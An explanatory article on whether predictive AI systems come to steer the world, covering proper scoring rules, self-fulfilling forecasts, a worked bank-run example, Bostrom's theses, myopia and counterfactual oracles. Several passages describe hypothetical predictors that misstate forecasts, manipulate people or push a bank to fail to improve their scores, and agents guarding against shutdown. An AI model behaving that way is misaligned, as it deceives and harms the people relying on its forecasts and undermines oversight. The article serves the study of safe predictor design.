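# Whether predictive systems come to seek control once they can act on the world

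## What prediction, control and embodiment mean in this dispute

A predictive system uses information about part of the world to produce a forecast, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the next word of a sentence, or the chance that a borrower will repay. Such systems seem to have no stake in what they forecast. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about whether that can change. Some argue that a good enough predictor, once its outputs can affect the world, will tend to influence the things it predicts, because influence makes them easier to predict. Others hold that a system can be excellent at forecasting without wanting anything. A third group traces any drive for control to feedback between a system's outputs and its later inputs, and a fourth traces it to having a body that can fail. These groups often mean different things by "agent" and "embodied",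 and defining those words resolves some of the disagreement.

### Predictors and agents

Here, a predictor is a system that its makers train or score only on how well it forecasts. A crude scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts as much as honest ones. Suppose a weather service earned a point whenever it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would lose nothing by announcing 100%. Statisticians avoid this with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can't expect to score higher by reporting something other than what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal condition. Write S(p, q) for the average score of a report p when outcomes follow the probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as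 S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if it is larger for every p other than q.

Two strictly proper rules recur in this literature. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities in the forecast. Someone who believes rain has a 30% chance expects a quadratic score of 0.58 by forecasting 30%, and 0.50 by forecasting either 10% or 50%.

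The logarithmic rule, with its sign reversed, is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a large language model to predict text, so a language model at that stage is a predictor. Later stages of training often reward outputs for how much human raters like them, and a system trained this way no longer fits the definition of a predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this kind of reward pushes models towards outputs that influence people instead of simply answering them.

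An agent, unlike a predictor, chooses its outputs because of what it expects them to bring about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were too wide for it to block.

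In one worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and ice sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the experimenter then usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

Thermostats are a less clear case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat keeps switching as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most products of reinforcement learning (training by reward) the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A predictor also comes from a selection process, which might favour systems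 whose forecasts influence events even if nothing inside the finished system evaluates consequences.

Agents and predictors can share much of their design. Both may contain a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. A chess program needs one to choose moves, and a commentator's program needs one to forecast who will win. An agent also ranks the predicted outcomes and acts on that ranking.

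### The bank forecaster

If a newspaper printed a forecast from a program with a good record, and the forecast gave a certain bank a high chance of failing, some depositors would withdraw their money. If the bank lost enough deposits, it would fail. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar example. The same thing can happen without computers, since a rumour of insolvency can bring down a bank with sound assets if enough depositors believe it.

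The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reports that he meant a false view of a situation that prompts behaviour which then makes the view true. Performative prediction is the more general term for a forecast that changes the chance of the event it forecasts, in either direction and whether or not the forecast started out false. A report that a road is clear can fill it with cars. A published warning that a bank will fail might lead the central bank to lend it money, and so prevent the failure. The strength of the effect also varies. In American banking history, runs struck strong banks as well as weak ones, but usually only the weak ones failed.

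Long before machine learning existed, economists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and thereby invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which are unpublished and affect nothing. If the outcome is plotted against the public forecast, each running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must touch the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal. A forecast at such a point is correct given its own effect on the world,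 and is called self-consistent, or a fixed point.

The curve may touch the diagonal more than once. In the bank example, a low figure might keep depositors calm and a high one might lead them to empty the vaults, so either would prove accurate if the newspaper printed it. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which figure to print, and much of the dispute is about what does.

Control engineers distinguish between open and closed loops. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop because it heats for its set hours however warm the building gets. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the boiler on and off according to the measured temperature. A predictor is in a closed loop if its outputs affect the inputs it later receives or learns from. A forecast that nobody reads leaves the loop open. A published forecast that moves money also leaves it open if the program never receives data on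 what happened afterwards and nobody uses the result to improve it.

The effects can feed back in two ways. The program may take in the next day's withdrawals before it forecasts again, in which case its input merely reflects a world it has helped to shape. Or its engineers may use the errors they measured after publication to adjust it or choose between rival versions, in which case its influence can affect which version they keep.

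Printing the forecast is an action in that it has effects. A forecaster steers when it chooses outputs for their effect on the outcome, and not only for their fit to it. The test from *Discovering Agents* needs care here, because a changed number is not enough to show steering. If depositors became more nervous, even an honest forecaster that takes account of its own readers would print a different number, since the true chance of failure would have changed. A forecaster would be steering if it favoured the high figure over the low one because a panicked bank is easier to predict than a calm one.

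Bengio and colleagues base their proposal for a safe predictor on this distinction. They separate honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same design in terms of reward, with a predictor that can forecast a change but gains no reward in training by causing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, likewise separates the need for accuracy from the wish to push events towards a particular result. It also points out that influence is sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction, as when doctors use a forecast of illness to prevent it.

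A model that affects its own data can lower its error by fitting present conditions better, which is ordinary learning, or by shifting the data towards something easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering". Steering does not require the model to want anything. Both improve the model's score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

### Three meanings of embodiment

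The claim that a predictor becomes dangerous, or becomes an agent, once it has a body can mean at least three things.

Embodiment may mean only that the system has actuators. An actuator is any channel through which outputs change the environment, such as a motor or a newspaper column, so the bank forecaster is embodied in this sense. The question is then whether gaining an actuator gives a system any reason to use it, or only lets the system act on dispositions it already had.

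Embodiment may also mean that the system is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy acts in real life. She is inside the environment she is trying to affect, smaller than it and made of the same stuff, so she cannot store a full model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. Most textbook theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. A forecaster who never publishes is close to Alexei's position, while one who publishes is closer to Emmy's, because an accurate model of the bank must then include the forecast. This raises the question of whether a system that must predict the effects of its own outputs has to treat those outputs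 as options to choose between.

Biologists and some neuroscientists usually use "embodiment" in a third sense, to mean having a body that fails unless it is maintained. An animal must keep its temperature, water and energy within limits or die. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects evolved creatures, even alien ones, to have motives concerned with food, air, injury and the like, but thinks an artificial mind need not share any of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposing view that it is biologically unrealistic to separate intelligence cleanly from values. The question is whether wants come from the need for maintenance, and whether a system without that need could have any.

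A system can have some of these three properties without the others. A factory robot has powerful actuators, but technicians maintain it, and its controller may not measure wear. The bank forecaster runs on a server that needs electricity, but other people keep the power on, and its forecasts do not depend on any measure of how much is left. An argument that holds for animals, whose bodies combine all three properties, may not hold for either machine.

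### Goals, and Bostrom's two theses

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. A person who files a tax return to avoid a fine has an instrumental goal, and so does a forecaster that seeks more data to forecast better.

A "drive for control" can mean either a want in its own right or a conclusion that an agent reaches anew whenever control would help. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, used "drive" for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an inner urge like hunger, and we wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns.

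Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows for exceptions: a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay clever for long. Since his definition of intelligence includes prediction, a proof that skilled prediction always brings a desire for control would bear directly on the thesis.

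His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals would help achieve so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi would have reason to acquire computers and to guard against anyone who might switch it off.

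An agent has this reason to survive only if it has a final goal that concerns the future. Even then, software that can copy itself or change bodies may have little reason to preserve any particular machine. The thesis describes what agents would do but does not establish whether a predictor is an agent.

People read the orthogonality thesis in at least three ways. The most modest reading is that, for almost any goal, a highly intelligent mind with that goal could exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, treats this as the basic claim and adds a strong form, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond what the goal itself requires. If aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the article argues that an agent that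 simply wanted paperclips would need no extra complication in its reasoning. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay critical of the idea, says the strong form implies that the length of such an agent's program would be roughly the length of the intelligent part plus the length of the goal plus a constant.

The third reading is about likelihood. It holds that one can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence, so training is as likely to produce one goal as another. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people shift from the first reading to this one without noticing, partly because "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated". Its author ran an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility, so the results mostly show how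 easily the wording affects people's answers. Bostrom does not hold the third reading. He writes that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a machine any chosen goal, and that simple goals would be easier to build in than human ones.

### Where the positions divide

Three questions separate the four camps, and the bank forecaster is enough to state them.

Training could reward influence even if nobody intended it to. Suppose engineers keep whichever version of the program made the smallest errors after its forecasts were published. A version whose forecasts happened to push banks towards predictable outcomes would have an advantage. Bengio and colleagues accept that selecting on errors measured after deployment would create this pressure, and they propose to train without it. Their critics can still ask whether a capable system might come to influence outcomes in some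 other way.

One question is whether actuators create drives or only serve existing ones. Giving the program a trading account would greatly increase what it could do to the bank, but it is much less obvious that the account would give the program a reason to do anything. Those who think reasons come from having a body that needs upkeep would say the account could not.

A drive for control, if it appeared, could be a means to accurate prediction or a final goal. A forecaster might influence banks only because doing so made its forecasts more accurate, and stop once it no longer did. That would be an example of instrumental convergence, and it would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A system that came to value control for its own sake would be harder to reconcile with that thesis. How much harder would depend on whether every capable predictor ended up that way or only those trained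 in a particular way.

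## The case that accuracy itself rewards steering the world

Proper scoring rules do not discourage steering, because even an honest forecaster scores better on average when outcomes are easier to predict. Under the quadratic rule, its expected score is 1 for an event it knows to be certain and 0.5 for a fair coin toss. If its forecasts affect what happens, it can raise its expected score by making outcomes more predictable.

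This argument assumes that forecasts affect the events they describe, that the system can work out how, and that some process selects outputs by the score they end up getting. It doesn't require the system to care about money, survival or power. The last of the three assumptions is the contested one. The system might do the selecting itself, by comparing possible forecasts before it issues one, or its engineers might do it by keeping whichever version performs best.

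Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, turned the argument into a short story in 2019, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine that answers questions about the future and trains it only to reduce its errors. An intern worries that the answers will shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Several answers could then prove correct, and the machine would have to settle on one. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the problems in the story, along with a nudge towards making the world more legible and predictable.

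Other characters see it differently. A mathematician points out that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what has already happened, and doesn't search for the output with the best score. An economist compares the machine's insides to a prediction market. Traders profit by knowing what others don't, so they might also profit by causing surprises, and the incentive could then favour disorder over calm. Demski later wrote that he did not endorse any character's view, and that the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of them was right.

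The machine in the story has no motors and can affect the world only through people who believe it. What the intern describes can happen only if there is more than one self-consistent forecast and some criterion for choosing between them. If the criterion is accuracy, the machine will choose whichever future is easiest to predict, regardless of whether people would want to live in it.

### What the bank forecaster gains by steering

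The bank example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a newspaper prints the program's figure p for the chance that the bank will fail, and the true chance then becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The bank has a 10% chance of failing if the paper prints 0%, but if it prints 100%, enough depositors panic to raise the chance to 90%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50%.

The program's score is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. For a yes-or-no event, this squared error ranks forecasts exactly as the quadratic rule does. If the forecast is p and the true chance of failure is f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the true chance. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true chance, and it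 is largest when that chance is 50%.

| Printed forecast | True chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst score in the table. Printing 0% adds a penalty of 0.01 for misstating the true chance, but it cuts the remaining uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09. The best-scoring forecasts also aren't self-consistent, since they express a certainty that isn't justified.

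The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for false certainty, which rules out forecasts of 0% and 100% but not steering. In this example, the best forecasts to print under that rule are about 4% and 96%, which make the true chances about 13% and 87%.

If the response to a forecast is symmetrical around 50%, steering reduces the expected error only when the bank's prospects move by more than half a point for each point in the forecast. Suppose the true chance is f = 0.5 + a(p − 0.5), where p is the printed forecast and a is how far the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The expected error is then 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²(1 − 2a). When a is below one half, every step away from 50% raises the error. With a slope of 0.3, for instance, printing 0% gives an expected error of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for printing 50%. When a is exactly one half, all forecasts give the same expected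 error, and when it is higher, the program does best by printing 0% or 100%.

That threshold depends on the self-consistent forecast being exactly 50%, where a small change in the true chance hardly alters the uncertainty. Elsewhere, much weaker influence is enough. For a sounder bank, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 12.5%, with an expected error of about 0.109. Printing 0% lowers the true chance of failure only to 10%, but it reduces the expected error to 0.10, the lowest possible. The newspaper would then be telling its readers that a bank with a 10% chance of failing had no chance of failing.

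Rewarding accuracy also gives the program no reason to prefer that the bank survives. In the table, the program scores equally well with a calm bank and a ruined one, so a small change in the bank's risk could decide which scores better. If the bank were two percentage points riskier, with f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p, the penalty would be 0.12 for printing 0% and only 0.08 for printing 100%, which would make a forecast of certain failure the best-scoring one.

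### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Whether a real program would print those extremes depends on how its engineers train it. Research on performative prediction distinguishes two kinds of forecast that training might produce. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its publication. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast, published in its place, would have scored better on the outcomes that then followed. For the bank, 50% is stable and the two extremes are optimal.

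Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data a stable model collects gives its engineers a reason to change it. Engineers can check for stability by gathering fresh data, retraining, and seeing whether the new model is better. Checking whether a model is optimal is harder, because data gathered under one model generally do not show what would have happened under another.

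Suppose the engineers begin with a forecast of 10%. They observe many comparable banks, find that 18% fail, and retrain the program to print 18%. Now 24.4% fail, and they retrain again. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, so after ten rounds the program prints about 46%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the general theorem, which guarantees that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. For squared error and a straight-line response like the bank's, the condition is that the slope of the response is below 1.

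In the symmetrical bank example, steering improves expected accuracy once the slope passes one half, and retraining still converges until the slope reaches 1. Between those two slopes, ordinary retraining settles on the forecast with the highest expected error. A process that optimized for accuracy in the way the argument supposes would not settle on that forecast.

It stops there because each round treats the observed outcomes as given. If the program prints 60%, the true chance is 58%, so a training step that compares the forecast with the outcomes moves the forecast down. A step that used the same scoring rule but also accounted for the bank's response would move it up, because 61% has a lower expected error than 60%.

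Engineers could reach the extremes without meaning to. Suppose they published slightly different forecasts for similar banks, kept whichever version made the smallest errors, and then varied that one. If they started from 50%, a version that forecast 40% or 60% would win the first comparison, and later rounds would move the forecast further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe deliberate methods of this kind, which deploy modified models and compare their errors.

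Such trials are one of four routes to steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how each could arise even if nobody set out to optimise through a forecast's effects. First, a model might search internally over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Second, selection between models might favour influence, either through evolutionary training or through competition between firms. Third, a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts begin to affect the world. Fourth, future developers might build powerful models by some method other than the gradual adjustment used today. Experiments on hidden incentives have tested the second route directly.

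### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a measure of accuracy that would not reward steering, specifically a proper scoring rule under which self-consistent forecasts score best. They mostly found that none exists. For every strictly proper rule, another forecast can outscore a unique self-consistent one, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world might respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

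This happens because the penalty for a small departure from an honest forecast is tiny. Under squared error, the penalty grows with the square of the departure, so shading the forecast by one percentage point adds only about one ten-thousandth. But the shaded forecast also shifts the true chance, and the resulting change in uncertainty is usually proportional to the shift. If the departure is small enough, the gain therefore exceeds the penalty. The exceptions are when the world doesn't respond to the forecast, or when the response happens to have no first-order effect on the expected score, as at the midpoint of the symmetrical bank.

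The more a forecast influences an event, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the event's true chance. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the gap can be up to half the slope. A slope of 0.2 therefore allows a gap of 10 percentage points, which is the error in the example of the sounder bank. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated rules for how the true distribution responded to the forecast. Across 948 completed runs, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are about 1.41 apart.

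Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for events with two outcomes. If the designer knows an upper limit on how steeply the true chance changes with the forecast, scoring rules built from exponential functions can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as the designer likes. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others, and the researchers proved that every rule with the desired accuracy does this. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two thirds and a few cents for one near one half, and a model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the penalties were large. With three or more outcomes, even the partial remedy fails, because some error remains that grows in proportion to the forecast's influence.

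Even a scoring rule that perfectly rewarded honesty could leave open which self-consistent forecast is made. In the paper's version of the bank run, the response curve has self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic rule gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected score, 0.82, and gives 60% only 0.52. Repeated retraining would also arrive at 10% or 90%, but for a different reason. Any starting forecast below 60% would lead to 10%, and any above 60% would lead to 90%. Retraining would not compare the two outcomes, so the newspaper's first forecast would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

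A forecast influences events through how people respond to it, so Hudson proposes that the decision maker ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The newspaper's program might give one figure for the chance that the bank fails if the central bank lends it money, and another if there is no loan.

This removes one kind of influence but introduces another, because the forecaster can now try to affect which response people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is about −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision maker takes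 the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.56 because the outcome of the worse action is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each according to the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. If one of them steers the decision towards something easier to predict, everyone's raw score rises by the same amount and nobody gains. A forecaster can then gain only by predicting the results of the chosen action more accurately than the others. Hudson proves that if the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action, then in every equilibrium it takes the best action and the forecasts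 about that action are honest. The guarantee is weaker for forecasts about the actions not taken, though some deliberate randomness in the choice can strengthen it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can have this property. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested the idea by training small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let the training adjust each model for the effect of its forecasts on the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the models learned to misdescribe actions that were hard to predict. This made them more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but less accurate about the full set, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both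 kept improving. In a second experiment, the zero-sum score also removed steering that models had already learned. A version that drew two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed it faster than cutting the link between forecasts and decisions did.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. If one forecaster had seen the bank's books and its rival had not, the first would expect to beat the rival on any action whose result depended on the books, so it would have a reason to push the decision toward such an action. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover how people will respond. In Hudson's example of a professor choosing where to have lunch, a forecaster that gives one figure per restaurant can still affect what the professor orders.

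### Choosing between forecasts that would all come true

The online essay *Predictors as Agents* argued that ordinary training would produce steering by itself. In its example, a model receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and learns to predict what the camera will show next. The researchers begin to use its predictions to decide whom to hire or which project to pursue. A powerful enough model would learn that its predictions affected what it later saw. To be accurate, it would have to output a forecast that would still come true after people acted on it, and in a complicated environment there would be many such forecasts. It would score better on some than on others, so, the essay argued, it would output the one on which it scored best.

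In the essay's everyday example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the model what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The model would choose between feud and reconciliation based on which was simpler to predict. In its extreme case, a vastly superhuman model finds a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave in a very predictable and possibly fatal way.

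The essay now opens with a retraction. The author considers a generative model, which produces predictions in proportion to how likely it takes them to be. Suppose the model has two self-consistent predictions, A and B, and produces A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Whichever it produces comes true. The events it then learns from are also 70% A and 30% B, so training doesn't push the model to change the split, even if B is much easier to predict in detail. The model will get better at describing both A and B, but it won't shift weight between them for the sake of accuracy. The author expects that the proportions might drift, with simpler self-consistent predictions gaining weight because models learn simple patterns more readily. The result might look strange, but it wouldn't come from a search for the easiest future to predict.

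The retraction is right about training that moves a model's outputs towards the outcomes it has observed. This includes the standard training of language models on text and repeated retraining on fresh data. The bank forecaster that settles at 50% is another example.

The retraction does not cover procedures that reward a prediction for its score. Suppose engineers ran two copies of the model, one that always produced A and one that always produced B, and kept the copy with the smaller errors. If B is easier to predict, they would keep the copy that produced B. Reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward would also make the model more likely to produce B, since B would receive a higher reward. The retraction also doesn't cover a model that has learned to compare possible predictions internally before it answers. The original argument holds for these systems, so its conclusion depends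 on the training method and on what the training happens to produce.

A model can also arrive at self-consistent forecasts with no incentive to prefer them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how this might happen through repeated use. Operators ask a predictor the same question many times, and each answer takes into account how people will react to the previous one. The answers change until one no longer provokes a reaction that would make it false. The predictor needs no knowledge of itself for this to happen, and two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could reach the same result.

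The same essay describes a second route to a self-consistent forecast. A predictor might have learned that some forecasting machine is always right, without learning how the machine works. To produce a plausible story about the future, it will reject any version in which the machine's forecast turns out false, and revise until forecast and outcome agree. Neither route favours the futures that are easiest to predict, although both can bring about a future that would not otherwise have happened.

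### One forecast at a time

A myopic predictor optimises each forecast separately and never gives up accuracy now for accuracy later. Myopia prevents some steering, but not all of it. In the table above, the program that prints 0% or 100% steers the outcome just to minimise its error on a single forecast.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, reach the same conclusion for large language models. They broadly favour using such models as predictors, and they think the aim of predicting well is unusually easy to train into a model because it is so simple. Even so, they argue that a model which myopically maximises its accuracy has an incentive to find a self-consistent forecast that is stable and likely, meaning one whose publication leads to the predicted result almost regardless of what else happens. If investors consult a model on share prices, it might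 predict a fall, cause a wave of selling, and so be right. Finding an exact self-consistent forecast is computationally hard, but they point out that an approximate one brings the same problem.

They do not claim that language models will generally behave like this. A model learns from text that already exists, so its own predictions never influenced that text. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages taking its influence into account. How the model behaves once people act on its answers depends on how it generalises. The training text contains many examples of people reasoning about the effects of forecasts, including their own, and a model could pick up the habit from them.

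Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if people refused to go along with any forecast that led somewhere terrible, this would only require the future to look good to whoever reads the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Even an obviously bad forecast can come true if each person does better by going along with it. For example, a shareholder who reads that the share price will fall is wise to sell, although all shareholders would be better off if none sold.

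Myopia does matter when the outcome of one forecast affects later ones. Suppose the newspaper prints a new figure every day, and the response f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p gives the chance that the bank fails that day. Once the bank fails, it stays failed, and later forecasts about it have no error. A myopic program, which minimises only the current day's error, does equally well by printing 0% or 100%, because each has an expected error of 0.10 that day. A program that minimises its total error over a long period does much better by printing 100%. If it prints 0% every day, the bank survives for ten days on average and the errors add up to about 1.0. If it prints 100% every day, the bank has a 90% chance of failing on the first day, and the expected total is about 0.11. The long-run program therefore has a strong incentive to make the bank fail, entirely because failure removes the error from later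 forecasts.

Only a predictor that optimises its long-run accuracy has a general reason to gather resources. More computers, better sensors or control over its operators would help it answer future questions, but a predictor that optimises only today's answer gains nothing from them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore assume that a purely predictive model would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making good predictions, unless it was predicting the behaviour of an agent that would. A predictor with a long-run goal might also try to influence which questions people ask it, or how many.

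The two kinds are not always distinct. When people feed a model's output back into it in a longer chain of reasoning, early outputs affect how hard the later ones are to get right. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even a model optimizing only its present answer might then choose early outputs that make later ones easier, if it were uncertain which step of the chain it was on or cooperated with copies of itself at other steps.

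Their proposed remedies mostly involve asking the model about worlds in which its forecast has no effect, such as one where nobody reads it or one set in the past. They would prefer a model that never factors in the influence of its predictions, but they doubt that they could specify every channel of influence or be sure that training would produce such a model. Consequence-invariant training is a later attempt to address that difficulty.

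### Finding out or overwriting

The bank forecaster can affect the world only by publishing a number. A system with stronger actuators could make its forecast come true directly. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft about mathematical models with finitely many states, says such a system can achieve perfect prediction either by identifying the hidden facts that determine the outcome or by overwriting them so that they no longer matter. To predict perfectly whether a bank will be open on Friday, for example, a system could study the bank's books until no doubt remained, or it could shut the bank on Thursday.

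The two routes need different resources. A system that identifies the hidden facts needs enough memory to hold them, so 20 bits of relevant uncertainty take at least 20 bits of storage. Overwriting them instead takes actions powerful enough to set the outcome regardless of the facts. Csaky adds that prediction also becomes easier if the target leaves out some of the facts. For example, a system asked only whether the bank will open its doors doesn't need to know who owns the bank.

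Empowerment, a standard measure of control in this literature, is how much an agent's actions can determine its future states, measured in bits. It is the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When each sequence of actions leads reliably to one state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach any of eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all lead to the same state has none.

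Csaky proves that neither prediction nor empowerment implies the other. A system that observes every hidden fact but whose actions have no effect predicts perfectly and has zero empowerment. A system that controls a large bank of switches connected to nothing else can have any amount of empowerment while having no information about the hidden facts. A third system overwrites its target with a fixed value, records that it did so, and then predicts the target perfectly without having learned anything.

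This supports the claim that a prediction score doesn't show whether a system understood its target or interfered with it, but counts against any broader claim that excellent prediction must bring wide power to control the world. Csaky demonstrates the narrower claim with a small benchmark. The hidden state is one of 16 equally likely possibilities, or 4 bits. The system can inspect the hidden state, which sets the target variable to that state's value, or overwrite the target with zero without looking. Either way, it can then predict the target perfectly, with a prediction loss of zero.

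Overwriting and inspecting score equally, so a tie-break decides between them, and in Csaky's benchmark it selects overwriting. When the system is then tested on the hidden state, it can only guess, because it has overwritten the target, and it succeeds 6.2% of the time. Under an alternative objective that explicitly rewards reducing uncertainty about the hidden state, the system inspects and succeeds every time. A tie-break that favoured inspection would have closed this gap, so the gap's size reflects the benchmark's design. In the bank example, steering scored strictly better, so no tie-break was needed.

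Csaky also identifies a condition where accurate prediction requires some control. Sometimes the informative observations are available only from certain positions, such as a camera angle with a clear view or having permission to read a database. If a system does not start in such a position and events will not bring it there, it can remove its uncertainty only if its actions can change its position. An auditor who must enter a vault to count the cash needs a way to open the door, but needs no influence over how much cash is inside.

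## The case that a predictor can have no stake in outcomes

A predictor has a reason to steer outcomes only if some process selects its outputs by how well they score after people have acted on them. If nothing in training does that, the predictor might learn to forecast its own influence as it forecasts rain, without any reason to use that influence. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about a design of this kind, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. *The Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, compares it to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whoever is sleeping under the tree.

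These comparisons show that something can predict without preferring any outcome, but not that a far more capable system, which has learned from the writing of people with goals, would also have no preferences. Several researchers have tried to prevent such preferences by keeping a forecast's effects out of its score.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system whose score depends on its answer only when nobody reads that answer. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. People then wait to see what happens and score the hidden answer on how closely it matches. When people do read the answer, the system gets a fixed score whatever it wrote.

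Suppose the device locks away one bank forecast in a hundred, and the bank has a 10% chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing. The expected squared error of a locked forecast p is (p − 0.1)² + 0.09. Steering the outcome would reduce the error by shrinking the second term, but a locked forecast can't change that term, so the program does best by writing 10%.

This arrangement can mislead readers. On the other 99 days the newspaper prints 10%, which is an honest forecast for a day when nobody reads it. If depositors respond to the printed forecast as in the earlier example, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the bank's chance of failing becomes 18%.

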